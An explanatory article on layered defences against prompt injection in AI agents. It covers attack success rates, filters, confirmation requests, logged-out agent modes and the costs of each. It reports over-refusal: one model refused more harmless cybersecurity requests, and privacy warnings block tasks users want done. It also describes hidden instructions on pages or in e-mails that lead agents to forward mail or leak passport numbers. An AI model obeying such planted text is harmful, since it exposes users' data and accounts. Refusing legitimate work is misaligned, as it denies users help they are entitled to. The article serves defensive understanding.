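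As part of its rapid response, OpenAI looks for attacks across its services, reproduces the techniques and uses them to improve its defences. An attacker who rewrites the text for every page is harder to block, because the developer must recognise the method instead of particular words.

A developer can also limit how often the assistant acts. An assistant that may send only one message an hour to an unfamiliar address cannot forward a whole mailbox before somebody notices. The limit would not stop an attacker from stealing a passport number, which fits in one message.

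### Layers of protection

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 published defences they examined.

Google and OpenAI accept that no single defence is enough, but argue that several imperfect ones can make attacks difficult and expensive. Suppose a model follows 5% of hidden instructions, a filter misses 20% of the resulting attacks, and the user approves half of the harmful actions that remain. If these failures are independent, an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5).

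Google tested one combination of protections, the warning with Gemini 2.5. In the calendar task, tree search succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning and 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it. If the two protections failed independently, together they would let through about 10.2% of attacks. The measured rate for the combination was slightly better, at 6.2%. The calculation is rough because it combines results from two models. The warning provided most of the protection in this task, but Shi and colleagues caution that it probably suits these simple tests particularly well and might do less against more complex attacks.

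Layers can also fail together. A hidden instruction might get past the model, the filter and the user because it looks like a normal business request, such as sending an invoice to a new supplier. An attacker who knows about all the layers can look for instructions like this.

The cost argument is strongest for mass attacks. If a malicious text costs $10 to develop and works on half of 1,000 inboxes, each victim costs the attacker 2 cents. If it works on only one, that victim costs $10, and many small frauds would no longer be profitable. The same protection might not deter a spy who wants one executive's e-mail, since he may be willing to spend thousands of dollars.

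Other layers limit the damage an attack can do rather than its chance of success. The Atlas agent can work without the user's account credentials, in a logged-out mode, so it cannot resign from the user's job or empty a bank account even if it obeys a hostile page. This mode relies on authentication, because websites refuse actions that require a login. Shi and colleagues also recommend combining robust training with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component and builds protection into the surrounding software.

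### Refusals, delays and confirmation requests

Protection can make an assistant refuse harmless requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious cybersecurity requests more reliably. It also reported that Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding tool. Training against prompt injection may not have caused these extra refusals, since Anthropic also trains its models to refuse misuse.

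Results from newer models suggest that developers can reduce this problem. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But these tests measure responses to users' requests, not how often an assistant ignores a legitimate instruction in a document, such as a colleague's note about where to send a report.

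The perplexity filter in Google's tests would flag one harmless e-mail a day for a user who receives 100, a 1% rate that Shi and colleagues consider high. The warning against revealing private information can also block tasks the user wants done. An assistant that always obeyed it would be safer, but it could not give a travel agent the passport number needed to book a trip.

Checking retrieved text with another model also takes time and money. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Using it to check a web page of 10,000 tokens would add at least 8 cents, or $8 for a task that involved 100 such pages. A smaller model would be cheaper and faster but might miss more attacks. The user also has to wait for each check if the assistant can't safely act until it finishes.

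Some protections require the user's attention. Atlas has a Watch Mode for sensitive sites, meant to keep the user aware of what the agent is doing, so delegating the work saves less time. The agent also asks for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an e-mail, and OpenAI advises users to check these requests carefully. But someone who approves 20 genuine requests a day approves 7,300 a year, may see only one malicious request in that time, and is likely to start approving requests without reading them. Asking only about unusual actions would make the requests rarer and more noticeable, but the developer would have to identify those actions correctly.

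OpenAI also recommends giving the agent narrow instructions rather than broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This gives attackers fewer opportunities, but many people want an agent so that they don't have to specify every step.

Suspending accounts is a particularly poor response to prompt injection. The hostile text appears in the victim's session, and any harmful action comes from the victim's account. An automatic system that suspends accounts for suspicious behaviour could lock out the victim without affecting the attacker, who may have no account. Security researchers who test assistants with hostile texts could also lose access. A provider can avoid most of these mistakes by pausing the affected task and blocking the source of the text, but it then has to work out whether the instructions came from the user or from something the assistant read.
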